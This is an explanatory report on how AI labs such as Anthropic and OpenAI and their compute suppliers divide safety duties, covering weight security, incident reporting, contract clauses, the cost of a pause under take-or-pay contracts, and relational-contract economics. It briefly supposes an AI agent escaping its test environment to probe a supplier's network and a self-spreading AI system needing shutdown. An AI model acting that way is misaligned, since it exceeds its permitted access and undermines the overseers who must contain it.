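# Contracts and informal coordination between AI labs and compute suppliers on safety

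## What AI labs and compute suppliers need from each other

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training these models and running them for customers takes data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips. Compute suppliers sell or rent out this hardware. A machine that runs a lab's model has to hold the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. A lab that rents its machines therefore depends on the conduct of people it does not employ. The supplier also depends on the lab, because the lab runs powerful software, some of which can act on its own, in the supplier's buildings and on its network.

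Companies usually manage this kind of dependence with a contract. But some of what labs and suppliers need from each other on safety is hard to write into a contract, and a breach would be even harder to prove in court. For those needs, they have to rely on what their staff tell each other and on both companies wanting to keep doing business.

### The suppliers

Cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates who owns and uses the world's AI chips. Most of the world's AI hardware belongs to a few very large cloud and internet companies, the "hyperscalers". Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI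 divisions presumably use mostly their parent companies' machines, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so a single management would handle any dispute. Disputes are harder to resolve for OpenAI and Anthropic because their suppliers are separate companies.

Smaller GPU clouds, or "neoclouds", such as Lambda, Nscale, CoreWeave and TensorWave, form a second group. They rent out graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which much AI work runs, and often little else. Some are very new. *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a six-year agreement with Volta, which had only just launched, so Anthropic had no past conduct to judge it by. Other suppliers started in related businesses. For most of its history, Akamai's business was speeding up web traffic. *Anthropic teams up with Akamai in $11.6bn cloud partnership* (Kelly, 2026) reported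 that it now supplies Anthropic with capacity for work on ordinary processors. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft takes some capacity from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers. A lab that signs with a large cloud company may therefore have its model running on a third company's machines.

Cloud companies' landlords provide the building, electricity and cooling, and a lab may have no dealings with them. TensorWave's recent deals show how many companies can be involved. In August 2026 it agreed to lease space on a Texas campus from the developer Fermi, with the chip maker AMD due to support its credit. The lease lapsed after the parties missed their deadline, according to ServerNews, in *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*. Shortly afterwards TensorWave signed a six-year agreement to run AMD chips for OpenAI in several other data centres. *TensorWave OpenAI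 deal* (Dina, 2026) also covers this agreement. A company other than TensorWave may control physical access and power at each of those sites.

Chip makers are at one end of the supply chain. Nvidia and AMD design GPUs, Google and Amazon design their own chips (the TPU and Trainium, respectively), and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates many of the most advanced designs.

Cloud providers and chip makers differ most in how much physical control they keep. A cloud provider's customer works remotely, while the machine stays in a data center where the provider's technicians can open the rack, swap a drive or cut the connection throughout the contract. A chip maker that sells a chip outright gives up most of this control when the chip ships, and the buyer decides where to put it and what to run on it. The maker can still refuse the next order, and customers need its repairs and software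 updates, but it has no technicians on site and ordinarily can't see what the chip is used for. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) conclude from this difference, in *Governing Through the Cloud*, that control through a cloud can be aimed at one customer or one job and changed later, whereas a restriction on chip sales is a broad measure.

When a lab leases chips, one company can own them while another controls the room that houses them. In some of Anthropic's arrangements, a special-purpose company borrows money, buys chips and rents them to the lab, and the chip maker Broadcom backs the debt, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*.

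### Suppliers that are also investors, resellers and rivals

Most large compute suppliers also have other business ties to the labs they supply. In a prospectus filed on 26 October 2026, ahead of selling shares to the public, Anthropic describes the big cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Amazon holds an economic stake of roughly 9% in Anthropic, and Google holds at least 6.6%. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Anthropic's Claude models through their own cloud accounts, a channel that brought in 48% of the lab's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. All three also offer competing models.

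Compute suppliers' stakes in AI labs give them less power than the size of those stakes suggests. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting Class N shares as "primarily strategic business partners", and thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* names Google and Amazon among them. These shareholders gain when the lab does well but have no ordinary vote on how it is run.

Microsoft has closer ties to OpenAI than Amazon has to Anthropic. According to *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), by the law firm BCLP, Microsoft has a large shareholding in OpenAI, access to its intellectual property until 2032, and the right to build its models into Microsoft products, while Amazon has no comparable rights over Anthropic's technology. This difference matters for safety because a supplier licensed to use a lab's technology has legitimate reasons to handle material that another supplier's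 staff should never handle.

Labs, or the groups they belong to, also compete with suppliers by renting out compute. SpaceXAI, which probably ranked fifth among the frontier labs by computing power in 2025, belongs to a group that now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* has the fullest public list of Anthropic's other compute purchases.

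| Supplier | Customer | What it supplies | Other ties to the customer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Anthropic | TPUs and cloud services | Investor, reseller, rival | Tom's Hardware; Hindustan Times |
| Amazon | Anthropic | Trainium chips and cloud services | Investor, reseller, rival | Tom's Hardware; Hindustan Times |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Nvidia GPUs through its Azure cloud | Reseller, rival | Tom's Hardware; Hindustan Times |
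| Microsoft | OpenAI | Azure cloud services | Shareholder, reseller, rival | BCLP |
| SpaceXAI | Anthropic | Nvidia GPUs | Rival lab | Tom's Hardware; Epoch AI |
| Broadcom | Anthropic | Leases of TPU capacity | Backs debt that pays for the chips | Tom's Hardware; Hindustan Times |
| Nscale, Lambda | Anthropic | Nvidia GPUs | – | Tom's Hardware |
| AMD | Anthropic | Instinct GPUs | – | Tom's Hardware |
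| TensorWave | OpenAI | AMD GPUs | – | ServerNews |

These ties give cloud providers conflicting incentives. A provider that has invested in a lab loses money if someone steals the lab's model, so it has its own reason to guard the model well. A provider that competes with the lab may profit from what it learns as a supplier, and Anthropic cautions in its prospectus that the cloud companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". A lab that tells its cloud provider about an embarrassing security failure may be telling both a shareholder and a competitor. Labs also can't easily switch providers. Anthropic says that moving its work would be "costly" and "time-consuming", and BCLP explains that once engineers have built and tuned a family of models for one kind of chip, switching to another takes a great deal of work and may reduce performance.

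### What the lab needs from the supplier

Labs first need compute providers to protect their model weights. Heim and colleagues would extend this protection to the model's architecture, the lab's algorithms and its training data, since a thief could use any of these. Large providers already spend heavily on guards, locked halls and network security, and one provider's spending can benefit several labs. Attackers have still broken into cloud companies. Heim and colleagues treat security as a responsibility of both the provider and the lab, because the provider's defenses don't help if the lab leaves its own accounts open.

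The lab also needs the supplier to vet its own staff. Security specialists use the term "insiders" for people whose position gives them access to the systems in question, which can include a technician who replaces failed drives or an administrator with remote access to the machines. The supplier hires these people, and the lab does not interview them. It may not know their names or hear when one leaves on bad terms.

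Labs also need suppliers to tell them quickly about incidents and share the records needed to investigate them. If an intruder gets into a data centre, the lab has to work out whether they reached the weights, but the traces are in the supplier's entry logs, administrator logins and network data, most of which the lab cannot see. Each additional company in the chain can delay this information. ComplexDiscovery's *What Akamai’s reported Anthropic deal means for legal-AI vendor risk* (2026) describes how a law firm that buys software built on Claude sees only the software vendor's logs, so it may never learn of a fault at one of the underlying clouds unless each company passes the news on.

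When a cloud company sells access to Claude through its own accounts, Anthropic needs it to keep safeguards switched on, find out who is buying, and report abuse that only the reseller is in a position to notice. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told investors in the filing that its customer checks vary by access channel, and that safeguards such as automated classifiers and monitoring may be circumvented, fall out of date or be "inadvertently disabled". Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through resellers, so a lapse there would put a large part of its business at risk.

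### What the supplier needs from the lab

A cloud provider controls the hardware a lab uses but has limited knowledge of the lab's work. It has billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues judge that it could probably use these to distinguish training a large model from running a finished one, and to measure how much computation each job has used. It cannot tell what data the lab trained on, or whether the lab ran a particular safety test, without access to the lab's code and data, which the lab wants to keep private. On such points the provider has to rely on what the lab tells it, at least until hardware can verify the lab's claims without revealing the data.

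When a lab's customers misuse its model, the lab and the compute supplier each hold part of the evidence. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking group using its Claude Code tool to try to break into about thirty targets, and it linked the group to the Chinese state. The lab can read the instructions that such a group types, while the supplier sees the machines and the network traffic and may be the one to receive the victim's complaint. The supplier wants to be told promptly if its equipment was used in an attack.

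AI agents, models that carry out long series of actions through other software, create the same need even when no criminal is involved. Labs test agents in closed environments, and an agent that gets out of one may reach the supplier's network, or another customer's machines, before anything else. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic lists unintended results of autonomy among its risks and cites recent cybersecurity incidents as an example. A supplier would want to know in advance that a hazardous test is planned, what its limits are, and whom to call at any hour.

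Finally, the supplier needs to be able to stop a workload. It can always cut the power to a whole hall, but that might interrupt a service that hospitals or banks rely on, and a mistaken shutdown could ruin weeks of work and the supplier's relationship with the lab. To stop only the right machines, the supplier needs the lab's help in identifying them and some understanding of when it may act without asking first. The lab will want to be sure that the supplier never uses this ability in a dispute over price.

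### Four roles for a compute provider

Heim and colleagues describe four roles a compute provider can play in safety. As a securer, it protects the model, related intellectual property and confidential data through physical security and cybersecurity. As a record keeper, it collects and retains high-level information about how customers use the hardware, which helps investigators after an incident. As a verifier, it actively checks customers' identities, the kind of work they are doing and some broad properties of their AI systems. As an enforcer, it restricts or withdraws access when a customer breaks the rules. The paper's examples of enforcement include disabling an AI system that spreads like a computer worm.

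A lab will generally welcome a compute supplier's help with security. It will want the supplier's records after a theft, but may like them less if they reveal the size of its next model to a competitor. The supplier's verification and enforcement are directed at the lab itself.

Heim and colleagues argue that the law should impose these duties. They compare compute providers with airlines, which must check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse boarding, and with banks, which must keep records and help stop money laundering. In their scheme, a regulator can ask the provider for information and investigate the lab. They hoped to build on their American case study, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

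Heim and colleagues recognise that a compute provider can enforce its own terms of service without any statute. But the provider wants to keep the customers it checks, and if it inspects them too closely, it may lose them to a less strict competitor. If it finds a problem, no regulator expects a report, and a provider that also owns shares in the lab has a reason to keep the problem quiet.

### A promise that no one will copy the weights

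A cloud provider can promise a lab that none of the provider's employees will copy the lab's model weights. If the promise is in a formal contract, meaning written terms that a court or arbitrator can enforce, a breach may entitle the lab to damages or to end the agreement. Alternatively, the provider's head of security can give her word to her counterpart at the lab, tell him which administrators have access, and call him when something looks odd. This is informal coordination, meaning cooperation that rests on information-sharing, personal ties, reputation or expected future business rather than enforceable terms. If the provider breaks an informal promise, the lab can't sue for breach of contract, but it may take its future business elsewhere.

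The value of either kind of promise depends on who can find out about a breach. A promise is observable if the other party can see whether it was kept, and verifiable if an outsider, such as a court or an arbitrator, can establish this. Suppose the lab notices a large overnight transfer from one of its servers, and an engineer at the provider admits in private that a colleague copied the model's weights. The engineer will not testify, the provider has deleted the logs on its usual schedule, and a lawyer could pass the transfer off as a backup. The breach is observable but not verifiable, so the lab can take its next order elsewhere but would struggle to win damages. If the logs were intact and the weights were found on the colleague's own drive, an arbitrator could establish the breach too.

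In the worst case, someone at the provider copies the model's weights and the lab sees nothing unusual, because the original keeps running as before. The lab can't enforce the clause against copying, or take its business elsewhere in response, until the copy turns up somewhere. Although a leaked copy would prove a breach, ten years without one would not prove that nobody had copied the weights. The companies can agree on measures that are easier to check, such as background checks or a rule that two people must be present whenever anyone opens a server. These make copying less likely, but a provider could follow all of them and still employ the person who copies the weights.

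The other kinds of cooperation also vary in how easily one party can tell whether the other has cooperated. A lab will often discover that a reseller has switched off a safeguard, but a supplier may never learn that a lab did not disclose a dangerous test. The question is when information-sharing, relationships and trust can secure such cooperation without a formal contract.

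## What compute contracts secure and what they leave out

A compute agreement usually consists of several documents. A master agreement sets the general terms, and each order form adds a set amount of capacity at a set price. In September 2025, for example, the neocloud CoreWeave announced that Meta had ordered up to about $14.2 billion of computing under a master agreement the two companies already had. Mayer Brown's *Portability of AI Compute Infrastructure in AI Acquisitions* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies that buy AI businesses, tells buyers to ask for amendments, order forms, service-specific terms and side letters along with the master agreement. Side letters record special promises outside the main text. Any of these documents could contain a promise about safety, and the type of clause largely determines what one party can do if the other breaks that promise.

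### The parts of a compute agreement

Service levels are the supplier's measurable promises, such as when it will deliver the machines, how much of the time they will work and how soon it will recover from a disaster. They suit safety duties that can be timed. For example, a supplier could promise to answer a lab's emergency call within fifteen minutes, and the lab could prove a failure from its phone records. The usual remedy for a missed service level is a service credit, which is a discount on the bill. Mayer Brown warns that ordinary credits may be inadequate even when a supplier fails to deliver reserved capacity, and a discount would do much less for a lab whose model weights had been copied.

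A security schedule lists protective measures, such as encryption, background checks and limits on who may log in as an administrator. A breach can entitle the lab to damages or, if serious enough, to end the agreement. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, promises in its published standard service terms that its staff have no technical means of reading or copying a customer's content on virtual machines that run on its Nitro hardware, and that it logs any use of the tools they do have. An outside firm has examined the design. The promise covers much of what a lab fears from a cloud provider's administrators, and a customer could sue if AWS broke it.

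Audit rights let one company, or an auditor it hires, inspect the other. Large cloud providers generally give customers an outside auditor's report instead of letting each one inspect the data centers. An audit clause is most useful where misconduct is hard to prove. A lab may never be able to show that a technician copied a file, but it can easily show that the supplier breached the contract by turning its auditors away.

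An acceptable-use policy restricts the customer. AWS's public policy forbids illegal or fraudulent activity and any use that violates the security of other people's systems. Under its standard customer agreement, AWS can suspend an account as soon as it gives notice if the account poses a security risk to AWS or to anyone else. Suspension is the fastest remedy in the agreement because AWS can act on its own, before any dispute is resolved. A lab has no equivalent way to control a supplier's conduct.

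According to Mayer Brown, compute contracts may also restrict security testing and certain uses of AI, and may cover the provider's access to telemetry, the data that machines automatically report about their own operation. A ban on security testing could stop a lab from measuring how well its model breaks into computers. If the ban exempts tests the supplier has approved, the lab has to describe each test in advance, which gives the supplier the warning it wants.

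Clauses on assignment and change of control govern who may take over the customer's side of the contract. Many compute contracts require the provider's written consent to a transfer, and some count the sale of the customer as a transfer. Such a clause could keep an unknown or hostile buyer out of a data centre. If the provider terminates the contract because it did not consent, the buyer may lose the capacity or have to pay the rest of the committed spending at once. Mayer Brown also notes that a provider with sole discretion over consent may seek concessions in return, so the same clause can serve purely commercial ends.

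Anthropic can leave most of its large compute agreements only if the supplier fails to meet its obligations. Tom's Hardware compiled the exit terms from the prospectus. The figure for Google below comes from a later amendment, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes.

| Supplier | Stated commitment | When Anthropic may leave |
|---|---|---|
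| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent | Default |
| Google | About $121.3 billion | Uncured material breach |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Uncured material breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Uncured material breach, or for portions not delivered |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Missed delivery or availability targets, or uncured material breach |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Missed delivery milestones or uncured material breach; either side may end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda does not secure its building lease in time |
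| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | Uncured material breach |

A material breach is a failure serious enough to defeat much of the purpose of the contract, and it is "uncured" if the supplier had a chance to fix it and did not. A supplier that hired technicians without background checks can cure the breach by running the checks, but it cannot cure a theft of model weights. A theft is a breach only if it shows that the supplier failed to do something it had promised. If the supplier promised and provided reasonable security, and a dishonest employee stole the weights anyway, Anthropic might have no right to end the contract.

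A contract can also set the price of a breach in advance. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, instead of cash for the chips it leases to Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the notes normally carry 9% interest, but 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". A security schedule could similarly cut the rent for every week the supplier fails to enforce a two-person rule. The lab would not have to prove how much the lapse had harmed it, but the two companies would still have to agree that a lapse had occurred.

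### Which terms the public can read

Cloud companies publish their standard terms for ordinary customers. A lab that spends tens of billions of dollars negotiates its own terms, and the public learns about them mainly when one of the companies sells shares and has to file documents with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator.

Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its prospectus in October 2026. Rijo lists five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, along with a chip lease, a credit agreement and two office leases. The list includes no cloud service agreement with Google, Amazon or Microsoft, which is where a security schedule for those clouds would most likely be. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it did file, including prices per pod of chips, the revenue targets behind Google's funding and the capacity units behind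 Amazon's. An SEC rule allows this for information that is not material and that the company treats as private or confidential.

The public can read summaries of how much Anthropic must pay its main suppliers and when it may leave the contracts, but not what those suppliers have promised about guards, administrators or incident reports. They may have made such promises privately, and a lab has good reason to hide a detailed security schedule because it could show a thief where the defences are weak. Anthropic's payment figures illustrate why a missing disclosure is weak evidence that no commitment exists. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that the company's table of contractual obligations was empty in the first confidential draft, in five confidential amendments and in the public filing of 26 October. A week later, Anthropic added hundreds of billions of dollars in obligations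 to the table.

A January 2025 staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) shows that compute contracts gave suppliers influence and information as well as payment. The FTC used its legal powers to demand information, some of it not public, about three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained shares in the labs' revenue, rights to be consulted, some rights of control or exclusivity, and commitments by the labs to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud. They also warned that a cloud partner could gain sensitive technical and business information that other companies lack. The report was about competition, so it is a poor guide to whether the agreements also contained strong security terms.

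### Who can act against misuse on Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock gives AWS customers access to AI models from many developers. Its published terms show in unusual detail how a lab and a reseller can divide the work of policing customers. AWS sells some of the models itself, such as Alibaba's Qwen. Anthropic sells its own models, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, so a company that uses Claude through Bedrock accepts a contract with Anthropic as well as AWS's terms.

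The August 2025 version requires customers to follow Anthropic's usage policy and answer reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and how they use the model. They must also tell Anthropic promptly if they believe someone has broken into their account. These duties to share safety information are enforceable, which makes them a useful comparison for informal ones. They work best with honest customers. A criminal who steals an account will not report the theft, and the real owner may not notice it.

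Anthropic's contractual powers extend further than its knowledge of what customers do. According to AWS's Bedrock documentation in 2025, AWS ran the models in its own accounts, which the models' developers could not enter, so the developers saw neither customers' prompts nor the models' answers. AWS ran automated checks for abuse, and Anthropic depended on it to notice violations. Customers value this arrangement because it keeps their data away from the lab, but Anthropic can make little use of its right to ask questions until AWS or someone else gives it a reason to do so.

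AWS can suspend a customer's account under its own terms. Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes that the customer is breaking the usage policy or that the service is under attack, and it owes the customer nothing for the resulting losses. It may also suspend customers if one of its own vendors cuts it off. A compute supplier that acted against Anthropic could leave thousands of uninvolved businesses without the model and without a claim against Anthropic, which gives the supplier another reason to hesitate.

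The financial remedies are small. Each side's liability to the other is limited to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and neither can recover lost profits. The cap does not apply when the customer has to defend Anthropic against a third party's claim, such as one from a victim of the customer's misuse. But a fraudster who spent $500 on the service and then disappeared won't pay the $500 in capped damages or the victim's claim. In practice, being able to suspend an account quickly protects more people than the right to claim damages.

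### Why the contracts stay incomplete

Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not specify what each party must do in every situation that could matter. All long contracts are incomplete to some degree. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that ownership matters in these cases because the owner of an asset decides how to use it when the contract doesn't. For example, a cloud provider that owns the building can decide whom to let in during an event the contract doesn't cover. The lab owns the model and can decide what to run on the machines, so each side controls something the other needs if they disagree.

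Compute contracts leave a lot open because they last a long time for the AI industry. Amazon's agreement with Anthropic runs until April 2036, and substantially all of Anthropic's commitments beyond 2030 fall between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Lawyers drafting a contract in 2016 would hardly have included a clause about an AI agent that leaves its test environment and probes the supplier's network. Today's lawyers can cover that case, but they are no better placed to foresee the hazards of 2036. They can instead write general duties, such as to act reasonably or consult in good faith. These duties cover more situations, but it is harder to prove that someone has breached them.

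Some safety terms fail because an outsider cannot apply them. A clause might forbid a lab from running a "dangerous" model on the supplier's chips, but a judge has no accepted way to decide whether a model is dangerous, and the people best able to explain the model work for the lab. Companies can hand such questions to specialists, as OpenAI and Microsoft did in 2025 when they assigned an expert panel to check any claim to have reached artificial general intelligence. They can also substitute a requirement that is easier to check, such as completing a list of tests, though a dangerous model could pass every test.

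Damages caps weaken even the clauses that a court could apply. Suppose that a theft of weights would cost a lab $50 billion, that the contract caps the supplier's liability at $10 billion, and that the lab has a one-in-ten chance of proving the supplier at fault. These numbers are invented. A new safeguard would lower the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point:

- the safeguard is worth 0.01 × $50 billion = $500 million a year to the lab;
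- it saves the supplier 0.01 × 0.1 × $10 billion = $10 million a year in expected damages.

If the supplier thought only about damages, it would refuse to spend $11 million on a safeguard worth $500 million. Raising the cap to cover the whole $50 billion would increase the supplier's expected saving to just $50 million, because the lab would still usually fail to prove its case. Logs good enough to make proof certain would increase it to $100 million under the old cap, so in this example better logs do more than a higher cap.

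Labs may be better protected than this calculation suggests, because large customers often negotiate a higher cap for breaches of confidentiality, but the caps in the labs' main cloud agreements are not public. They may also be worse protected, because a lab's loss from a stolen model would consist largely of lost profits, which many contracts, including Anthropic's Bedrock terms, exclude altogether. The calculation also omits harm that a thief might do with the model to people outside the contract, and the future orders that a careless supplier would lose, which no clause caps.

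Legal remedies are also slow compared with the incidents they address. A thief can copy a model out of a building in hours. Under the Bedrock terms, the parties have 45 days to settle a dispute informally before either may begin arbitration, and a party that wants to end the contract for a material breach must give 30 days' notice and a chance to fix the problem. Either side may still ask a court for an urgent order, which could stop a known company from using stolen weights but would do little about an unidentified thief. In the first hours of an incident, a lab depends on the supplier's engineers being reachable and willing to help.

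### What a pause costs under take-or-pay

Payment terms can also affect safety, although nobody writes them for that purpose. A lab that finds something alarming in a model may want to pause training. If it rented computers by the hour, it could return them and save the rent. But Anthropic's largest cloud contracts are take-or-pay, so it owes for the agreed capacity whether or not it uses it. According to the Wall Street Journal's summary, which thezvi quotes, the money for Google, Amazon and Microsoft is due "regardless of actual usage".

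The sums Anthropic reports have grown with each filing. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* recounts a September 2026 Reuters report on a confidential draft, in which Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. About 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. The amendment of 2 November put the total at $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after 30 September. The amendment of 10 November raised these figures to $900.9 billion and $70.7 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Substantially all of the total is for computing and infrastructure.

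Some of this money may not be spent. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the earlier total, or 24%, is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval. The agreement with SpaceXAI, for instance, has a 90-day exit from early 2027. National Law Review notes that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements without a fixed amount.

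Spread evenly over the year, $70.7 billion comes to about $2.7 billion every two weeks. A pause in developing new models would idle only part of that capacity. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If that share holds for the coming year, two weeks of idle research capacity would cost about $1.8 billion, compared with about $460 million at the first half's actual spending. The first figure is based on payments due and the second on recorded expenses, so they are not exactly comparable, but the idle capacity in a pause is clearly becoming much more expensive.

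The $1.8 billion is a rough figure. Payments will probably rise during the year as suppliers deliver more machines, so a pause next summer would idle more computing capacity than a pause this winter. The 66% also includes running the Claude models that Anthropic's staff use in their daily work, which might continue during a pause in training. If only the training of the most capable model stopped, the idle share would be smaller.

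Anthropic owes the $1.8 billion whether or not it pauses, so the money is not an extra cost of pausing. In a pause, it loses the work the machines would have done. A lab that rents compute by the hour spends less when it pauses, and can weigh that saving against the losses from delay. A lab with take-or-pay contracts saves nothing by pausing, and because it has already paid for the next two weeks of training, continuing adds almost nothing to its bill.

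Anthropic can afford a pause of this length. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Infobae, so $1.8 billion is a little over 1% of its reserves. On 18 November it priced its share offering at $83, which would bring in about $79 billion before fees from the shares the company itself is selling (Anthropic, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that it plans its computing around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still meet its obligations if sales are weak, EconoTimes reports. The same margin would help carry the company through a pause.

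The strongest objection to this calculation is that research machines would not have to stand idle during a pause. Anthropic describes its computing as a single resource shared across all its work, and says that customers want more than it can supply. In the third quarter of 2026 it used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, or about $760 million every two weeks. Rijo reports that this compute cost significantly more than comparable capacity under Anthropic's multi-year contracts. During a pause, Anthropic could move research machines to serving customers and buy less of this expensive capacity. It could also sell more. In the first half of the year it spent only about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers, so a short pause in research could even raise its profit for the quarter if it found buyers for the freed capacity.

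How far this reply holds depends on the reason for the pause. If the lab is worried about a model still in training, it can keep selling the older ones. If the fault is in a model that customers already use, using more machines to serve it would make matters worse. Demand may also fall. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic is bound to its suppliers for years while its customers can leave at any time. An incident alarming enough to stop research might drive some customers away in the same week. In a long pause, the lab would also have to sell its older models against rivals' newer ones. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic does not intend to slow down unless the rest of the industry does, which suggests that it worries more about its competitors than about the cost of compute.

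A compute contract could let the lab defer payments for a few weeks after it declares a safety emergency and add the missed weeks to the end of the term. A supplier that has borrowed money to build the data centre would charge for that right, because its lenders expect the rent on time. It would also want proof that the emergency was real, because a lab with too few customers would want to stop paying too, and the supplier might not be able to tell a safety pause from a slump in sales.

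## When an informal promise holds without a court

A supplier might let a lab defer its rent during a safety emergency, even if no clause required it, because it hopes to sell to that lab for many more years. Economists call this a relational contract, an unwritten agreement that both sides keep because they value the future relationship more than what they would gain by breaking the agreement. The promise can still be precise. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) avoids the term "implicit contract" because it suggests vagueness, when the parties often need to understand clearly what they have promised. The promise can also cover conduct that the parties can observe but couldn't prove to a court.

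### The condition for keeping a promise

Suppose a cloud provider has informally promised a lab that two people will be present whenever anyone opens a server that holds the lab's model weights. Four quantities determine whether the provider has a financial reason to keep this promise:

- *v* is the profit the provider earns each month from the lab while the relationship lasts.
- *u* is the monthly profit it would earn from the same machines if the lab left, for example by renting them to its next-best customer.
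- *c* is the one-time gain from breaking the promise, such as money saved on staff.
- *d* is the discount factor, the value today of one dollar that will arrive next month. It is below 1 because a dollar in hand now can earn interest.

If the provider breaks the promise, it gains *c* this month. The lab finds out and leaves, so from next month the provider earns *u* instead of *v*, and it loses *v* − *u* every month from then on. Next month's loss is worth *d*(*v* − *u*) today, the following month's is worth *d*²(*v* − *u*), and so on. The total loss is therefore *v* − *u* multiplied by the sum *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …, which never stops but has a finite value. Call this sum *D*. Multiplying every term by *d* gives *d*² + *d*³ + *d*⁴ + …, which is *D* without its first term. So *dD* = *D* − *d*, and *D* = *d*/(1 − *d*). The provider keeps its promise if the gain is no larger than the loss:

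*c* ≤ (*d*/(1 − *d*)) × (*v* − *u*)

As an invented example, suppose *d* is 0.99 (interest of about 1% a month) and the provider earns $20 million a month more from this lab than it could elsewhere. Then *d*/(1 − *d*) is 99, and the limit is 99 × $20 million = $1.98 billion. A provider that could save $3 million by dropping the two-person rule would do better to keep it. But if the provider also builds its own models and could gain $5 billion by studying the lab's weights, the prospect of losing this customer would not deter it.

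The calculation assumes that the lab discovers the breach within a month and leaves. A provider that expects to escape notice has less to lose by breaking the promise. The calculation also assumes that the relationship would otherwise last forever, which is unrealistic for an AI company. Baker and colleagues note that this assumption is usually relaxed by supposing that the parties "die together at a random date". If the relationship has a 5% chance of ending each month for reasons unrelated to the promise, the provider should count only 95% of next month's gain, so the adjusted *d* is 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405. The table keeps the invented gap of $20 million a month.

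| Monthly chance that the relationship ends anyway | Adjusted *d* | Largest gain from cheating that the promise can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | $1.98 billion |
| 1% | 0.9801 | $985 million |
| 5% | 0.9405 | $316 million |
| 10% | 0.891 | $163 million |
| 50% | 0.495 | $19.6 million |

Even a 1% monthly risk that the relationship will end, which gives it an expected life of more than eight years, halves the limit. At a 50% monthly risk, the promise holds only if the gain from breaking it is no more than about one month's extra profit. A neocloud that is running out of money may therefore become unreliable even though its managers, staff and promises have not changed. The lab may not know how close the neocloud is to failing.

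A known final date weakens an informal promise more than a risk that the relationship will end. If both companies know that they will stop dealing with each other after December 2030, the provider has no future business to lose that December, so it will break the promise if it gains anything by doing so. Both companies can foresee this in November. The lab will either rent the machines in December anyway, because it needs them, or refuse to, because it expects the provider to cheat. Either way, the provider's conduct in November doesn't affect its December income, so it has no reason to keep the promise in November either. The same reasoning applies to October and to every earlier month, back to the first. Game theorists call this unravelling. Companies avoid it if they might renew the agreement, or if other customers are watching.

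### Joint gains and ownership

Baker and colleagues model one party that makes a good and another that uses it. Both can see the good's quality, but neither can prove it to a court. The user promises a bonus for high quality and pays it only because it wants the arrangement to continue. If either party breaks its word, they trade without informal agreements from then on. The condition for the promise to hold is the same as above, except that it uses an interest rate *r*, so 1/*r* replaces *d*/(1 − *d*), and it adds up both parties' temptations and gains. Their largest total temptation to cheat must not exceed 1/*r* times their combined gain from the relationship over their best alternative.

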